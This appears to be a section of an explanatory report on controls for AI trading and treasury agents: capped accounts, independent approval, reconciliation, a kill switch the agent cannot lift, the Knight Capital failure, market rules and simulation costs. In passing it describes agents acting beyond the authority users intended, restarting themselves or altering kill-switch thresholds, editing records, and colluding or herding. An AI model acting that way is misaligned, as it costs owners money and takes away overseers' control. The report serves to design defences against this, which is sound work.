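Barings' London office kept Leeson trading by sending him money without checking what it was for. Giving an agent a separate account that it can't refill guards against the same problem. The memecoin agents were limited in this way because their keys could swap tokens but not move funds. Robinhood also keeps agents in a dedicated account with spending limits, and Wang and Saxena argue that such an account should never be able to borrow against the owner's main one.

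Approval must come through a channel that the agent can't use. At the broker tastytrade, an agent has to request a trial run of an order before placing it. The trial run returns a token that permits the real order, but the same agent can collect the token and use it within 60 seconds. This process catches careless mistakes, but it doesn't require anyone else to approve the order.

A human approver can also miss a dangerous order. Two of the brokers in the study, IBKR and TradeStation, require the customer to approve every order, yet both allow orders with no upper limit on the loss. An option sold without protection looks like a routine trade that earns a premium. The person approving it should see the broker's calculation of the worst possible loss, not the agent's description of the trade.

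For a treasury agent, new money includes loans, transfers from other accounts, and automatic margin top-ups. The approver should ask which position needs the money and check the answer with the exchange or bank. A limit on the monthly total is as important as a limit on each request, because money can go out in many instalments, as it did at Barings. Margin calls are harder to control because they come with a deadline, and refusing one can mean liquidation at a bad price. An owner can decide in advance how much the company will commit to each position and let the exchange close the position when that money runs out.

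A separate account doesn't always limit the loss to the money in it. Wang and Saxena describe a fund that sold unprotected natural-gas options. In 2018, after the price of gas jumped 18%, the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone. The clients might also have owed their broker money.

### Reconciliation before the next order

A limit works only if the data used to check it are accurate. Rusnak appeared to stay within his limits at Allfirst because he supplied false trades and prices. An independent process should therefore read positions, cash and prices directly from the exchange or bank and compare them with the agent's records. If they differ, it should block orders that add risk until the difference is explained.

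False account data can cause escalation even in an agent that isn't chasing losses. Wang and Saxena cite the TradeTrap experiment, in which researchers tampered with the account data an agent received. Its return went from a gain of 0.9% to a loss of 61%, and its capital use rose from 21% to 647%. A leverage limit based on the broker's records would have caught the increase, but one based on the same false data could have missed it.

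Reconciliation can miss a problem if it runs only at set times. Leeson's staff removed the balance of his hidden account at month-end and restored it the next day. Reconciling before each order that adds risk avoids this gap, although slow bank records will cause some false alarms. The agent should not have permission to write to the records or mark a difference as resolved.

### A shutdown the agent can't lift

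A kill switch is a control that stops an agent from trading. It should cancel the agent's waiting orders and withdraw its permission to place new ones, and a separate person should hold the power to restore that permission. If the agent can restart itself or change the threshold that triggers the switch, the switch is only a warning. Of the 22 options systems that can place orders, five have both monitoring and a kill switch outside the model.

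The switch that halts trading also has to work without a decision from the model. TradingAgents takes more than four minutes to make one decision, and a price can fall a long way in that time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found no halt that bypasses the model in any of the 15 designs it reviewed.

A treasury agent needs a narrower shutdown than a trading agent, because a company still has to pay wages and suppliers. Software can block new investments and borrowing while still allowing payments that a person has already approved.

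**Knight Capital shows why a person watching a screen isn't enough.** The American broker was installing new trading software on eight servers, but a technician missed one. On 1 August 2012, old code on that server kept sending orders after earlier ones had filled. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

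Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any system that could block orders. Knight built up positions of more than $6 billion, so at the average rate it would have passed $2 million in about a second. While trying to fix the error, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

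Knight's losses came from faulty software, not from an attempt to recover earlier losses. Language-model agents also trade far more slowly than that software did, but they are still fast compared with a manager who checks the account once a day. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions between daily checks. If it doubles its stake after every loss, six losses in a row, which take half an hour, could be enough to lose most of its money.

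### What trading rules require

The SEC's 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers and dealers with direct access to a stock exchange or similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through them. They must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. They must also control these checks themselves. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight, which paid $12 million to settle the case.

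The rule covers the broker, but usually doesn't directly cover a person or company that connects an agent to a brokerage account. It protects the broker and the market more than the customer. It doesn't require limits to tighten after losses, so an agent could lose most of its owner's money without exceeding the broker's limit. It covers only securities, so many crypto trades fall outside it.

European rules go into more detail. They define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides features of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. That describes a language-model agent well. A standard known as RTS 6 applies to investment firms that trade this way and requires:

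- limits on the price, value and number of orders before they reach the market
- market and credit risk limits that suit the firm's capital and strategy
- a kill function that can cancel any or all unfilled orders
- monitoring in real time, with alerts within five seconds
- a cut-off after a set number of repeated executions, which only a designated employee can lift

The last requirement comes close to a limit on doubling because it would interrupt a strategy that kept repeating the same trade. But the firm chooses how many repeats to allow, and the count doesn't depend on whether the trades lost money. An ordinary company whose treasury agent hedges through a bank is generally not an investment firm, so these duties apply to the bank instead. They also don't apply to someone who runs an agent on a personal account.

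FINRA Rule 2360 also requires US brokers to approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading, including selling options without protection. Wang and Saxena propose that brokers give each agent its own approval level, separate from its owner's. An experienced investor could then keep permission for risky trades without passing it to the agent.

### What regulators have said about AI agents

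Regulators have mostly worried about many agents acting alike rather than one agent trying to recover a loss. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. That December, FINRA warned in its annual oversight report that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended to give.

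The Bank of England then began using scenarios and simulations to study herding, in which agents all buy or sell together (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). It rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, urged central banks to adapt quickly. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that the Bank was considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that could halt trading if faulty AI systems threatened financial stability. Such a switch would stop a crash in progress, but it would not protect the owner of a single agent that was emptying its account.

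Other regulators were still deciding what to do in late 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees US futures markets, scheduled a forum for 28 October on whether and how its rules apply when agents trade for someone else (EconoTimes, 2026, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*). Hong Kong's securities regulator planned guidance based on broad principles that would keep people accountable (Srinivasan, 2026, *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*). In November, Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder for others to trade (reported in Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). None of these statements proposes a limit that tightens as an agent loses money.

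### What the limits cost

A shrinking cap can force an agent to sell at a low price. Suppose the $10 million account holds the full $20 million and the price falls by 2%. Equity drops to $9.6 million and the cap falls to 1.2 times equity, so the agent must sell about $8.1 million of its $19.6 million position. If the price then returns to its starting level, the account recovers to only $9.84 million, instead of the $10 million it would have reached without the forced sale.

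An agent that starts well below its cap avoids most of this. With a $10 million position and no borrowing, the price would have to fall by more than 5% before the rule required a sale. Owners can also apply the cap only to new purchases, but the drawdown can then exceed the 10% limit. For example, if an agent with $11.5 million of positions stops trading at a 4% drawdown and the price falls another 10%, its drawdown reaches 15.5%.

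Selling becomes more dangerous when many agents do it together. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested this in a simulated market for one stock. The researchers first recorded how three recent language models traded 300 shares in different situations, then ran hundreds of simulated agents that made the same choices. After large price falls, agents based on DeepSeek's model usually sold losing positions instead of doubling down, but 400 of them deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

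The researchers then compared two responses to a 3% loss. When the agents stopped trading and kept their shares, they no longer made the crash worse. When they had stop-losses that sold the shares, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price falling by more than half. The first sales lowered the price, which triggered other agents' stop-losses and led to more sales. The researchers therefore recommend that an agent that breaches its limit stop trading instead of selling its shares.

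That advice is better for the market than for some owners. The simulated agents had no borrowed money, so they could safely wait for the price to recover. An agent with high leverage can't, because the exchange may liquidate its position while it waits. DXAP's fixed stops helped mainly by closing such positions before liquidation. The two findings are compatible because the DXAP fleet traded at prices from a much larger market, which its simulated orders couldn't move. Low leverage reduces the conflict between the market's interests and the owner's, because it lets an agent stop without selling and still survive a further fall.

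Spreading orders out also helps. In the simulation, a fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents that each made a decision every four minutes. When the intervals between their decisions varied from one to ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in 13% of runs, but with 600 agents the market still crashed almost every time. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks was never triggered in the headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the price fell too gradually.

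Halts can also disrupt ordinary markets. One tested halt froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. With 400 agents, it went off by mistake 0.6 times per calm hour for DeepSeek's model and 2.4 times for Gemini. A looser threshold reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5 and still prevented most of the damage in a crash.
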